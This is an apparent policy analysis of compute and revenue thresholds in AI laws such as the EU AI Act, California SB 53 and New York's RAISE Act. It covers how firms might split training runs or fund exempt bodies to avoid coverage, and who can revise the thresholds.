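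Companies can also pay an exempt body to do work that the law would make harder for them. Andy Baio, a writer and technologist, called this "AI data laundering" in 2022. His examples included the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI, the company behind it, had paid for computing and helped fund LAION, the German nonprofit that compiled the list of images used in training. University researchers in Munich had also worked on the model.

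The EU Copyright Directive of 2019 lets research organisations copy protected works for scientific research, unless a company has both decisive influence over the organisation and preferential access to its results. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures. In September 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION, partly because Kneschke had not shown that any company had such influence and access. LAION had also published its dataset free of charge.

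New York's exemption for academic research could use a similar test. Suppose a company pays a university to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, then fine-tunes the result and sells it. The university's research is exempt, and the company could argue that it never used enough computing itself to be a frontier developer. Under the copyright test, the university would lose the exemption if the company controlled the research and received the model before anyone else. It would keep the exemption if the company had a month's early access but no say in the research. Denying the exemption to all company-funded projects would be simpler to enforce, but it would exclude Apertus, which Swisscom supports, and Ai2, which has a large commitment from Nvidia.

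### Splitting companies and training runs

The American state laws count an affiliate's revenue only when one company controls the other or both have the same owner. A start-up therefore counts only its own revenue if a technology company supplies its computing and holds a minority stake in it but does not control it.

Counting all revenue together can also work against a university. A private university with a teaching hospital may have billions of dollars in yearly revenue, much of it from patients. If a six-person laboratory there trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, California could treat the university as a large frontier developer and require the full safety framework. Morrison Foerster points out that California has no equivalent of New York's academic exemption. Legislators could count only the revenue of bodies that fund the model or profit from it, but companies would then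 have a reason to disguise their funding.

The state laws stop one company from splitting a training run into stages, but two companies might still be able to split one between them. Suppose one trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and the other downloads them and trains the model with another 9 × 10^25. The final model has had 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP of training, but neither company has used 10^26.

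Casper and colleagues propose several rules to prevent this:

- Regulators would treat organisations in a formal partnership as one developer.
- A developer might have to count an open model that it had released itself in the six months before the new project began, unlike open models from others.
- Every developer would produce an itemised account of its computing that an auditor could check.

They cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as a warning against counting costs too narrowly. Its developers reported direct development costs of under $6 million, which excluded the cost of a stronger model whose outputs had helped to train it.

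The six-month rule could hurt an honest consortium. Suppose one publishes a base model trained with 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the larger Apertus model, and three months later starts a project that trains it for another 4 × 10^24. It would have to count

6.74 × 10^24 + 4 × 10^24 ≈ 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above the EU's upper threshold. An unrelated laboratory that downloaded the base model and did exactly the same work would count only 4 × 10^24. The consortium could reduce its total by waiting another three months before it started, which would help nobody. An exception for groups that publish their data and code along with the weights would fix this, because a company trying to hide a training run would be unlikely to accept those terms.

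A volunteer project whose contributors use several universities' computers would also find it hard to keep itemised accounts. Casper and colleagues would let developers estimate when exact records are unavailable, and suggest that regulators or standards bodies could publish guidance on how much error to tolerate. That would help a project like EleutherAI more than a company with one cluster and a finance department.

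### Who can change a threshold

A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve, so it matters who can change it.

| Threshold | Who can change it | What they had done by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Planned a review for 2026 but changed nothing |
| California SB 53: 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Left the numbers alone, though officials recommended baseline standards for all AI companies |
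| New York RAISE Act: the same two numbers | The legislature; a new state office can add reporting duties | The legislature rewrote the test in March 2026, and the law starts in January 2027 |
| UK Category 1: 7 million or 34 million users, with certain features | The minister, by regulation, after research and advice from Ofcom | Set the numbers in February 2025 and has not changed them |

The Commission has the strongest duty to act, because the AI Act requires it to adjust the compute threshold when technology makes this necessary. It must do this by delegated act, a law it writes under powers from Parliament and the Council. In February 2026, its priorities for the year included a review of the threshold (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). By April it had still not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated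 regulatory threshold a looming test*), although experts and EU governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to cross a threshold based on 2023 technology. The EU amended the AI Act in May. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026, describes later deadlines for high-risk systems but no new compute threshold.

The Commission's lower line, 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model, is much easier to change because it appears only in guidelines. The Commission raised it tenfold between the draft and the final version, after a one-month public consultation. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. EleutherAI's Comma model falls below this line, so the protection that helps EleutherAI most is also the easiest for the Commission to withdraw.

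New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules and can require more reporting. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that an American regulation generally cannot override a definition in a statute. The office therefore probably cannot lower the 10^26 threshold, but it can add to the duties of a nonprofit already above it.

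In Britain, the minister could amend the Category 1 rules to settle whether Wikipedia, which is still on Ofcom's watch list, falls into that category. Officials objected in 2024 that Ofcom could not yet do more research, but the first rules have now been in force for almost two years, so that objection no longer holds.

### Fixed numbers and official discretion

A number in a statute lets a developer know its position before it spends any money, but legislators are slow to correct it. The GDPR reform took 18 months to get from the Commission's proposal to Parliament's vote. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls in 18 months by a factor of

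6^1.5 ≈ 15.

A compute threshold that legislators updated at that speed would be well out of date before it took effect.

In SB 1047, which was later vetoed, California legislators tried to write a definition that would not become outdated. The May 2024 version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. This definition would have kept up with more efficient training methods, but it would have covered more and more small developers. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, it could have covered models the size of Apertus within two years.

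The final version of SB 1047 had the opposite effect. Legislators removed the performance test and covered a model only if it used enough compute and cost more than $100 million. If a run of 10^26 FLOP cost $178 million and the price of compute then halved, the same run would cost $89 million and the law would no longer cover it. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

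Leaving the whole decision to officials also carries risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to define which models developers had to report and to update the definition regularly. The order set an interim threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The department's reporting rule was still only a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. American courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they expect clear authority from Congress for major decisions. An agency that lowered a threshold under a vague clause could lose in court, leaving developers unsure of their duties until the case ended.

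If officials have discretion over thresholds, they may change the rules in the middle of a nonprofit's project. A company can pay people to follow every consultation, but EleutherAI, with 15 staff, could easily miss one that lasts a month. Discretion has also helped small developers, as when the Commission set a higher threshold for general-purpose models. Legislators could therefore let a regulator raise a threshold quickly but require a new statute, or two years' notice, to lower it. Because lowering the threshold would take time, the regulator would also need the power to designate individual small models with dangerous abilities, as the Commission can already do.

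### Partial remedies

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. This pushes them to review an old threshold, but the effect depends on what happens if they do nothing. Under SB 1047's final text, the old compute figure would have stayed in place if the agency had missed its deadline, so developers would have known which threshold applied. A clause that ended an exemption would leave the organisations that relied on it without that protection. The federal draft of June 2026 would stop states from regulating AI development for only three years, which may be too short for a nonprofit to plan, train and release two models.

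Scheduled reviews are less disruptive. The Commission would review the new definition of mid-sized firms within five years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms* (2026). Five years is reasonable for a definition based on staff and turnover, but at a sixfold yearly gain, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of almost 7,800 in that time. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing compute thresholds every three to six months. That would be too frequent for a university unless the law judged each model by the threshold in force when its training began. If a regulator lowered the threshold from 10^26 FLOP every six months to match the sixfold gain, it would be 1.7 × 10^25 after a year. A year-long run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would begin far below the threshold and finish above it.

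Legislators could instead tie the threshold to the current frontier, for example by covering every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute used for the largest known model. This would protect universities as long as they stayed far behind the leading companies, without amendments to the law. But a company could lose its duties because a competitor trained a larger model. If the largest training run grew from 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, and a company with a model at 3 × 10^26 would no longer be covered, even though its model was no safer. Companies also rarely disclose their training compute, so a regulator would have to collect the figures in confidence and publish a new threshold each year. A relative threshold suits a law about the leading companies, but it would not address older kinds of model that remained dangerous.

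Advance rulings would help most with questions about status, such as whether a partner's sales count as monetisation. The developer describes its plans to the regulator, which must stand by its answer as long as the description was true. The US Internal Revenue Service offers such rulings to taxpayers, though its standard fee runs to tens of thousands of dollars. The AI Act's procedure for disputing a model's systemic-risk status gives less certainty, because the upper-tier duties apply until the Commission agrees. A university that kept training while it waited for an answer could fall behind on those duties.

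A useful scheme for small developers would be free, set a deadline of perhaps 60 days for an answer, and protect the applicant until its model was released. The regulator could publish each ruling without the applicant's name, so other projects could rely on the reasoning. Companies would also apply, some of them to find out how close to the legal limit they could go. The regulator could limit this by reserving the scheme for applicants below a certain budget, but that would add another threshold.
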